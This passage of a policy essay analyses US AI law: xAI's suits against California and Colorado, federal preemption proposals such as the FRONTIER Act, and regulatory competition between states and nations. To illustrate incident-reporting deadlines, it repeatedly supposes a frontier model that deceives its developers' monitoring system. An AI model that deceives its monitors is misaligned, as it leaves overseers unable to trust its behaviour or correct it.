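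The court refused to block the law on 5 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, which did not show that the company would probably win. Law360 adds that xAI had not shown that the law would affect any trade secrets. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win with better evidence. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's July brief in the appeal, which argues that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

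This case may matter more to SB 53 than the pork case does. SB 53 also requires developers to publish information they may want to keep private, so a developer could challenge it as compelled speech without raising interstate commerce. A developer could make that claim whether or not it leaves California. If the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI, developers would have a new argument against SB 53.

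### xAI's suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026, xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination". The law, SB 24-205, would have required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and school admissions. National Law Review lists xAI's grounds:

- Free speech: the law would force xAI to change Grok's answers to fit Colorado's views on fairness.
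- Interstate commerce: the law would apply to any AI system that affects even one Colorado resident, wherever its developer built it, and xAI might have to retrain its models for the whole country.
- Vagueness: terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care" don't tell a developer what it must do.
- Equal protection: the law exempts the use of AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

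xAI's commerce argument is essentially the one Andreessen Horowitz made against SB 1047. The retraining part is weak after the pork case, because the pork producers also said they would have to change their operations nationwide. xAI would have a stronger argument if it showed that Colorado was regulating uses of Grok with no real link to the state. The vagueness claim is surprising because the amended SB 1047 also used a "reasonable care" standard, and Musk had said California should probably pass that bill.

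On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law makes companies discriminate, because they would have to adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid unequal results. It also argued that the law's diversity exemption permits discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's civil rights division, called such laws illegal for making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

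In January 2026, the Department of Justice set up a task force to challenge state AI laws under President Trump's executive order of December 2025. The attorney general's memo creating it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the order's objection to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". But the department's complaint against Colorado does not mention effects on other states, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes.

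The Justice Department did not raise the interstate-commerce argument for a procedural reason, so its silence is not proof that it thinks the argument is weak. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an automatic right to join an equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is important to the public, and the judge let the department in on that basis. The equal-protection argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which impose no duties concerning race or sex, so the department would need a different theory to challenge a frontier safety law.

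### No ruling on Colorado's law

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado would not enforce its law until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it. Colorado agreed to this pause, which was not an injunction. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly requested the pause, and a magistrate judge approved it on 27 April. The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

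In mid-May, Colorado's legislature then passed SB 26-189, which repeals large parts of the 2024 law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires companies to tell people when they use AI in important decisions and to explain unfavorable decisions, according to Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*.

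Colorado had begun to reconsider its AI law before xAI sued. A state working group proposed a much narrower law on 17 March, three weeks before the lawsuit, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had tried and failed to amend it in 2025. The lawsuit may have helped the replacement pass so quickly, since lawmakers introduced it on 1 May and the state Senate passed it six days later.

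The case was still open in mid-November 2026. Under the April order, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules, and it may amend its complaint to challenge the new law instead. Colorado may not punish any violation, including violations of the new law, that occurs before the court rules on that request or within two weeks after the ruling. The docket showed no request from xAI yet. The only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

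### Minnesota and the frontier safety laws

xAI sued Minnesota on 29 July 2026 over a law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. xAI claims that the law would make platforms liable even if they had taken state-of-the-art steps to prevent such images, according to Mealey's' *X.AI Sues, Seeks To Block Minnesota 'Nudification' Law* (2026). The Justice Department filed in support of xAI again, and a judge was considering an injunction in August, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

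Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act in court by the end of November 2026. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, which may explain the lack of challenges to them, but SB 53 has applied since January 2026. xAI sued California over summaries of training data, so it is unlikely to have left SB 53 unchallenged out of reluctance to fight the state. Perhaps SB 53 burdens developers too little to justify a lawsuit, or they are waiting for the Ninth Circuit to rule. The lack of a challenge doesn't show that SB 53 is constitutional.

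### Reach and the relocation threat

Critics who warn that developers will leave a state because of its law must assume that the law doesn't apply to developers elsewhere, but the argument that the law is unconstitutional usually depends on it reaching beyond the state. The table compares three possible laws.

| What the law covers | Can a developer avoid it by moving? | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
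| Training inside the state | Yes | Low, because states routinely regulate what happens within their borders |
| Models offered to the state's customers | Only by also giving up those customers | Moderate, though the pork case favors the state |
| All frontier developers, wherever they train and sell | No | High, because the state would be regulating people with no connection to it |

In the same letter, Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers could avoid SB 1047 by leaving California and that the law would place a tremendous burden on interstate commerce. These criticisms don't strictly contradict each other. A law that covered only developers inside California could still burden interstate commerce, since those developers sell their models across the country. If developers could easily avoid the law by moving, its benefits to Californians would also be small, which would help the firm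 under the *Pike* test. But the burden would then be small too, which undercuts the firm's claim that it is tremendous.

Critics can also combine the two points and argue that a narrow law drives developers out while a broad law is invalid. This argument works against the first and third laws in the table. It largely fails against the second, because a developer can't avoid that law by moving and the pork case makes it hard to challenge. Legislators who want this protection should tie each duty to offering a model in the state, which SB 53 doesn't clearly do. They would then have weaker control over models that developers keep for internal use.

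xAI took the opposite side of the dilemma from the founders who warned about relocation. In its complaint, quoted in KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), it objected to Colorado's "onerous, nationwide requirements". A company that faces nationwide requirements can't escape them by moving to another state. A lawsuit offers more, since a developer that wins is free of the law and keeps both its offices and its customers. xAI had its headquarters in Palo Alto when it sued Colorado, less than four months after suing California.

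## Whether federal law would replace state rules or only remove them

A developer that can't escape a state law by moving, and doesn't want to fight it in court, can still hope that the federal government will override it. Since December 2025, the White House, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and members of Congress have worked toward this. Their measures differ in which state laws they would displace, what federal duty would replace them, and how long the change would last.

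From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A developer that learns at noon on a Monday that a model has dangerously deceived its monitoring system will have to tell the state by noon on Thursday. If a federal deadline of 15 days replaced New York's, the developer would have another 12 days.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). He signed Executive Order 14365 a month later, but a president can't enact such a standard alone. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and it made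 states with such laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after they have paid to build their networks.

The order does not itself override any state law or impose any duty on developers, so New York's Thursday deadline would stand. The state would risk a lawsuit and losing some broadband funding. The Senate had removed a similar funding condition from the budget bill five months earlier.

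Several states with Democratic governors enacted AI laws despite these risks. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July. Between those signings, Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reports. The Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota, but neither lawsuit was about catastrophic risk. Colorado had begun to reconsider its law before xAI sued and has since rewritten it. The order has not removed any state's frontier safety law.

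### White House pressure on Utah

The administration had more success with a Republican state. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, and considered it "unfixable". Every member who voted on the bill in a House committee supported it, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast.

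The letter had no legal force, but it could work because Utah's Republican legislators, unlike the legislatures in Albany and Sacramento, had political reasons to listen to a Republican president. Utah was left with neither a state rule nor a federal one, but only for as long as its legislators go along with the White House. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Voters weigh many issues in a primary, so his win doesn't prove that they wanted his AI bill, but opposing the White House on AI did not end his career. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

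### The March framework and the FTC's proposed statement

The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in the legislative framework it released on 20 March 2026. The framework displaces no state law until Congress acts on it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it and warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge".

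On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This claim of conflict preemption depends on a clash between the state law and a federal one. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency understands the law, so a judge could disagree with it.

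Even a judge who accepted the FTC's theory would have little reason to apply it to New York's deadline for reporting incidents. The FTC mainly enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and a developer can meet the deadline without deceiving anyone. The FTC's statement also would not create a federal duty to report incidents.

### The June draft

Only Congress can both remove a state rule and replace it with a federal rule that binds developers. In February, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for doing both, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. He called the 2025 moratorium a "messaging amendment" and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. He wanted the federal government to "go first and define where the lanes are", and said this would need 60 Senate votes, and therefore support from both parties.

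The Great American AI Act, which he and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released as a draft on 4 June, would have barred states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. In return, it would have imposed many of the duties that California, New York and Illinois had chosen, such as publishing safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concludes that the ban would have affected these three states' frontier laws most.

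For some other state laws, the draft offered much less in return. In an FAQ, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) named two California laws that it would displace:

- AB 2013, the law that xAI is fighting in court, makes AI developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have required transparency only from frontier developers.
- SB 942 requires AI companies with more than 1 million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have had a federal standards agency write voluntary standards instead, and so would have removed that duty without replacing it.

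The draft spared laws on the use of AI, but many state laws don't separate use from development. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. In a 16 June letter, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, from 42 states predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court against state measures.

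New York's 72-hour rule would have faced the same difficulty. The state could argue that a report about a model already on the market doesn't regulate development, but that argument would fail if the model deceived its monitors during internal testing. If New York lost, nobody would have to report the deception in the example, because the draft's list of reportable incidents left out models that deceive their developers. The federal deadline for listed incidents was 15 days.

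The ban on state rules would have ended after three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the main federal duties would have expired then too. A state that had not repealed its law could have enforced it again, unless Congress renewed the ban.

The technology trade groups BSA and ITIC supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen criticized its preemption clause, Hendrix reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The leaders of a Democratic AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Representative Ted Lieu, had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte.

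### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills to match House committee jurisdictions, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They introduced the frontier safety part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, after seven weeks of comments. The table draws on a summary of the draft by Rep. Lori Trahan's office and on the text of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

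| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| End of the ban on state rules | After three years | None |
| "Large" developers | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
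| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Reports of models deceiving their developers | Not required | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Federal power to suspend a model | No | Yes |

The July bill therefore adopted New York's deadline. In the example, the developer would still have to report by noon on Thursday, but to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of to New York.

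Keith reports that in December Fiefia was criticizing a three-year block on state rules. The FRONTIER Act drops the time limit, so its ban would last until Congress repealed it. Fiefia's complaint that three years is too long in AI applies even more strongly to such a ban.

### The duties in the FRONTIER Act

The bill sorts developers into three groups, and each larger group must also meet the duties of the smaller ones.

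- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Under Secretary, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it follows the framework.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a federally licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier assesses whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

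The verifier's task is broader than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, however weak. The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry them out. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and no state law grants a comparable power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully did so could go to prison for up to 10 years.

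These duties would also cover a model that a developer uses only inside a Texas office, which California and New York would struggle to regulate. For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws with rules that are stricter in most respects.

### What section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. It leaves states free to regulate the use of AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. If Utah passed HB 286, for example, the state could probably enforce its rules on child protection plans but not its rules on public safety plans or incident reports.

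The word "new" could mean state duties created after the federal law, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their existing ones. It could also mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, and New York could then argue that its 72-hour deadline adds nothing new. Trahan's office said it aimed the clause at all three states' laws, so a court would probably read it more broadly. If the sponsors want that result, they could easily delete the word.

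The clause also does not clearly cover rules on how safe a model must be, because its three areas all concern information about a developer's safety work. The bill plainly displaced the reporting rules that New York kept, but on a literal reading it might have allowed the stricter ban on unreasonably risky releases that the state dropped in 2025. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with a federal system in which the Secretary of Commerce decides when to suspend a model. That argument might well succeed, but the courts would have to decide it.

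California's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies would probably survive preemption, since they are duties toward employees and do not concern public disclosure or audits. If they were preempted, the FRONTIER Act would not replace them, because its sponsors left out the federal whistleblower protections that were in the draft.

### Developers that would lose a state duty and gain no federal one

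The federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but section 9(b) protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a developer trained a dangerous model with half that much computing, the FRONTIER Act would require nothing of the developer, and no state could require a safety framework or incident reports either. None of the three states covers such a model now, but California's legislature expected that smaller developers might one day need a separate law. The FRONTIER Act would stop California from passing such a law on these subjects.

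The gap could grow because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could extend the duties to those developers.

The FRONTIER Act's different definition of a large developer would also shift some duties between companies. A frontier developer that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $700 million on AI over three years must publish a safety framework in California today, but would not have to under the Act. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the same period would need a framework and a yearly audit for the first time. The second kind of company may be more common, since AI startups often spend investors' money long before they earn much.

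### The months between the state and federal duties

The ban on state rules has no separate start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Most federal duties would begin later. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework and arrange their first audit, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state safeguards would end immediately and permanently, while a working market for audits would take years to develop.

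Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the day New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect. If the model in the example deceived its monitors in March, New York could not enforce that deadline, and the federal office might not be ready to receive reports until 30 June. The developer might therefore have no duty to report the deception to anyone. A separate duty to tell law enforcement within 24 hours would apply from the first day, but only if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

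### State attorneys general as enforcers

New York's attorney general would keep some power under the FRONTIER Act. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports that developers send to the Under Secretary, and could then sue developers for missing the federal deadline.

The federal penalty for a single late report could also be larger than New York's. It is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that took 15 days to report the deception would be 12 days late and could owe up to $12 million. In New York, it would owe at most $1 million for a first violation if a court treated the delay as one violation. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, thought that a similar formula in the June draft might be weaker than the state laws, because those laws don't clearly limit penalties to $1 million a day when a developer commits several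 violations.

The US attorney general could take control of enforcement. If the Justice Department sued a developer over a late report, New York could not file its own suit and would have to pause any it had already filed. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could bring a weak case and settle it cheaply, a risk New York doesn't face under its own law.

### The November rewrite

Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn section 9(b) into a floor. The outline would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with few people involved (recursive self-improvement). These details come from a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize.

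Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. A floor would let states keep legislating on the same subjects as Congress, provided their rules were stricter. That is hard to reconcile with Obernolte's position in February, when he wanted Congress to make clear which matters belong "only at the federal level".

If the rewrite keeps the 72-hour deadline, it would displace California's 15-day deadline but match New York's. It is unclear from accounts of the outline how the bill would treat an equally strict state law. In Politico's version, the bill would preempt only "less stringent" state laws, so New York's deadline would survive. Broadband Breakfast reports that "more protective" laws would stand, which might exclude a law that is only as strict as the federal one. The full text was not yet public in late November.

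New York's rule would be safest if Congress went back to a 15-day deadline, since 72 hours is plainly stricter. Even then, the laws could be hard to compare, because the June draft had a longer deadline than New York's but also required reports of some incidents that had harmed nobody, which the state laws mostly don't. If a court compared the laws rule by rule, New York could keep its faster deadline for the incidents on its list, and developers would report the others to the federal office within 15 days. If the court compared the reporting systems as a whole, it would have to decide whether faster reports or reports of more incidents protect people better.

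### Who decides which rule is more protective

Unless the final text says otherwise, judges would decide whether federal law had displaced a state's rule, most likely after the state sued a developer and the developer raised that defense. That could take years, and courts in different parts of the country could disagree.

Congress could instead let a federal agency decide which state AI laws stay in force, as it did with California's car emissions rules, which need a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency. This would be quicker, but under the July bill the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who would make the decision. A president who opposed state AI laws could therefore choose that official.

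Congress could also specify in the statute how courts must compare the laws. For example, it could require them to compare rule by rule and always treat a shorter reporting deadline as more protective. That would settle New York's case, but it would work less well for audits, where one state might require more frequent checks and another more thorough ones.

### How industry and privacy groups responded

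A federal floor would give companies little of what they want. Schruers told the December panel that he wanted a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." With a floor, developers would have to follow the federal rules and still watch every state for stricter ones. They would gain some uniformity only if the federal rules were strict enough that states saw no need to add to them.

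Alan Butler, EPIC's director, favors that approach. He told the panel that Congress should match the strongest protections in state laws and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since it takes its deadline from New York and Illinois and its yearly compliance audit from Illinois. The remaining disagreement is over whether states could respond to dangers that Congress did not foresee, as Butler wants, or would have to wait for Congress, as they would under a federal ceiling.

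Some critics of preemption would accept the July bill even as a ceiling. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Another release there shows that an AI auditing institute called it the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted improvements. Auditors would gain business from the bill, so the institute's praise is less telling than Public Knowledge's endorsement. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support.

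### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* calls congressional preemption "far less likely" as a result, because Democratic proposals would generally make federal rules a minimum that states can exceed. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, while Republicans still controlled the House. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the new members take office, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

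Democrats can't easily pass a floor either. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and then the signature of President Trump, whose administration has opposed binding AI safety rules. To override a veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republicans who wanted a ceiling would need 16 Democratic senators, and Democratic leaders in both chambers would have to agree to hold a vote. Each party can therefore block the other's version, and state laws remain in force while they disagree.

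A compromise is still possible. Some Democrats might accept a strict federal law that displaced a few state rules, as Trahan did in July. Supporters could also attach a compromise to the annual defense bill, which the president would be reluctant to veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so the poll is weak evidence of support for frontier safety rules.

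The elections also strengthened the states. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may now pass frontier laws. Companies would then have more reason to want a federal standard, and Democrats would have more state laws to protect from it.

Democratic leaders of House committees have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. In the example, the report would be due by noon on Wednesday, a day before New York's deadline. But a developer that ignored this request would face no penalty under any of the federal measures so far. Without a new federal law, only the states can fine a developer for reporting late.

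## How competition between states differs from competition between nations

California fears losing AI companies to Texas much as national governments fear losing them to other countries, so both states and countries have an incentive to regulate too little. But a developer can move between states more easily than between countries, and Congress can set rules for every state, while no legislature can set rules for every country.

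### The shared incentive

Suppose a safety rule would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster in the United States, preventing an average of $100 million of harm a year. If the harm fell evenly across the population, a state with 12% of the country's people, slightly more than California's share, would receive $12 million of that benefit. Suppose the rule would also cost the state $15 million a year, with $9 million going to compliance and $6 million in business lost to other states. The state would be $3 million worse off, so it would decline the rule.

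The law benefits the country as a whole. The $6 million in business has only moved within the country, so the national cost is $9 million and the net gain is $91 million. Even if the whole $15 million were a national loss, the country would still gain $85 million.

A country can also reject a rule whose worldwide benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose a rule would cost a country $15 million and prevent $100 million of harm worldwide. If the harm were spread evenly by population, a country with 4% of the world's people, about the US share, would gain $4 million and reject the rule. The United States could decide differently if most of the harm were to property. It produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, so it would then gain about $25 million and accept the rule.

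The state's position gets worse if developers leave. A town that turns away a smoky factory gets cleaner air, but a state that drives out a developer is still exposed to the same catastrophe, since a cyberattack can reach it from anywhere. If the developers responsible for half the risk moved away and dropped their precautions, the rule would prevent only $50 million of harm. The state would gain $6 million of that and still pay its costs. A country that lost its developers would face the same problem.

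States still have reason to pass cheap rules. If a disclosure law cost a state $2 million and prevented $20 million of harm nationally, including $2.4 million within the state, the state would be $400,000 better off. California and New York have acted roughly in line with this calculation. Both kept publication requirements and dropped bans on risky releases, although legislators also had other reasons.

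A state with few AI developers has less to lose if they relocate. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, but most of the cost of its audits will fall on companies based elsewhere. The European Union is in a similar position, because most of the leading AI companies it regulates are American. Illinois and the EU can both be stricter than California without losing many local jobs, but they have more reason to worry that companies will withhold products.

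### Moving people, money and products

Relocation, and the leakage that follows from it, is more likely between states than between countries because people can move freely between states. An engineer in San Francisco can take a job in Austin without government permission, but most American engineers would need a visa to take a similar job in London or Beijing. The difference is smaller for money, since investors already fund AI companies and data centers abroad.

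The single national market also makes relocation cheaper and therefore more likely, because a developer that moves to Texas can still sell to Californians without tariffs or customs checks. But a California law tied to sales still applies to the developer if it keeps those customers. The national market also makes developers less likely to withdraw from California, because withholding a model from Californians alone would be awkward when they travel freely and many work for national companies.

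States have fewer ways than nations to respond when a developer leaves, which again makes leakage harder to prevent between states. The Constitution limits their power to restrict trade, so California could not charge a special fee on models from Texas to make up for weaker rules there. A national government can impose tariffs on a foreign product or refuse it entry, subject to its trade agreements. It can also restrict exports of advanced chips, which affects what foreign developers can train even if they never sell a model in that country.

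### A common legislature and common courts

Congress could greatly reduce leakage between states by setting a strict minimum standard for all of them. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and they can usually leave. The EU is a partial exception, because its laws apply in all 27 member countries.

States share a legislature in Congress, but this reduces leakage only if Congress chooses to regulate. Congress could also remove a state's rules without replacing them, as the House voted to do in 2025. No international body could do that to a country's AI laws without the country's prior agreement.

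States can also coordinate without Congress. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that states can pioneer policies while working toward harmonization, which they considered critical to reducing the burden on developers. New York, for example, copied much of California's SB 53. Countries can copy each other too, but their legal systems differ more.

A developer has less to gain legally from moving to another state than from moving abroad. If Californians won damages against a company that had moved to Austin, the Constitution would generally require Texas courts to honor the judgment. An old exception for penal judgments might make it harder for California to collect a fine. Countries have no such general duty to each other, so a developer that moved all its assets abroad could be much harder to punish.

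### Military rivalry

US states don't threaten each other militarily, and if a developer moves from California to Texas, its technology remains in the United States and available to the same armed forces. A country that falls behind a rival in AI may lose military power as well as jobs, which adds to the cost of regulating. If the United States valued the lost military power at $20 million a year in the worldwide example, its total cost would rise to $35 million, and it would reject the rule even if it stood to gain $25 million.

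Rivalry can therefore weaken a country's rules even if no company is likely to move. It also makes companies less likely to move to the rival country, because a government that considers frontier AI vital to its defense would try to stop a leading developer from taking its models and staff there.

### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

On a Wednesday in May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company would try to comply with the EU's rules, but "if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations". By Friday he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

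Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said lawmakers would not be "blackmailed". The Decoder (2023), a technology news site, argued that OpenAI had never planned to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

OpenAI was already based in the United States, so Altman was threatening to withdraw from the European market rather than to relocate. The EU enacted the law the following year, and OpenAI continued to serve Europeans.

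The threat could still have had an effect before anyone had to carry it out, as could the threats over the state bills. Altman told Reuters that the draft would be "overregulating", but that he had heard it would "get pulled back".

### The products Apple and Meta withheld

Andreessen Horowitz told Senator Wiener in August 2024 that it was not "far-fetched" to fear that developers would leave California or stop serving it. The firm cited Apple and Meta, which had recently said they would withhold AI products from the EU. These cases are better evidence than Altman's remark because both companies did withhold them.

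| Product withheld from the EU | Announced | Law at issue | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | June 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Reached EU iPhones and iPads in March 2025 |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text | July 2024 | GDPR, the EU's privacy law | Meta put a newer multimodal model, Muse Spark, on the EU market in April 2026 |
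| Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, on iPhones, iPads and watches | June 2026 | Digital Markets Act | Still unavailable in late 2026 |

The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to rivals. Apple cited the law as its reason for delaying three features in 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024). Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, called this a "stunning, open declaration" that Apple was disabling competition, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Apple released Apple Intelligence to EU iPhone and iPad users on 31 March 2025 (Apple, 2025), about nine months after announcing the delay.

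Meta gave a different reason. It wanted to train on Europeans' public posts, but regulators had made it pause the plan in June 2024, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Its European customers could still get its next text-only model. Meta also planned to release the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has a privacy law almost identical to the EU's, because it said EU regulators took much longer to interpret the law.

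Meta's assistant reached 41 European countries in March 2025, according to Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025). The Decoder reports that the assistant handled only text and that Meta had not trained the model on EU users' data. Meta resumed training on that data the following month, according to Associated Press' *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025).

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) dates Muse Spark's entry to the EU market to 8 April 2026. Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026) confirms that the model processes images, video and audio. European consumers may have received it later, since Linington (2026) reports that Meta's consumer rollout began in the United States. Even so, Meta ended its refusal to offer multimodal models in the EU within about 21 months.

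Apple's dispute with the EU continued in September 2025, when the company asked the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The European Commission, which enforces the law, replied that it had no intention of doing so, as Fortune (2025) reports. Apple then withheld Siri AI in the EU. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the law would have required it to let rival assistants access users' private data and control users' apps without essential protections. Apple had offered to launch Siri AI while it spent 18 months introducing a safer way for rivals to connect.

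The Commission disputed this account. Its spokesman said that nothing in the law prohibited Siri AI and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Neither side gave way in the following months, and Fakti's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses* reports that Apple still had no date for releasing the assistant on EU iPhones.

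Europeans can still use Siri AI on a Mac. The Digital Markets Act's duties cover the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not that of the Mac, so Apple withheld Siri AI only where the duties applied or, on watches, where it needed a paired iPhone. This is good evidence that the law influenced Apple's decision, although Apple may also have hoped that disappointed customers would pressure the Commission.

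### What the European cases imply for California

In the European cases, Apple objected to a competition law, and Meta objected to privacy law, according to Axios. Andreessen Horowitz thought the cases were especially worrying because SB 1047 resembled the EU's AI Act in some ways, such as its definition of AI, but neither company was objecting to that act. The cases therefore show that companies will withhold AI products over regulation, but not how developers respond to safety rules.

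The disputed duties also affected the products. Apple would have had to open its system to competitors, and Meta could not train on data it wanted to use. SB 53's reporting duties give developers much less reason to withhold a model than SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have. Meta's different treatment of Britain suggests that uncertainty about a law matters too, and SB 1047 was the vaguer of the two bills.

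California's size protects it less than Wiener assumed. The EU has about 450 million people, more than 11 times as many as California, yet Apple and Meta still withheld products from some European users for a while. California could lose a product in the same way, though separating its users from other Americans would take more effort. Neither case is much evidence about relocation, since both companies kept their headquarters in California throughout.

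### Which findings apply to countries
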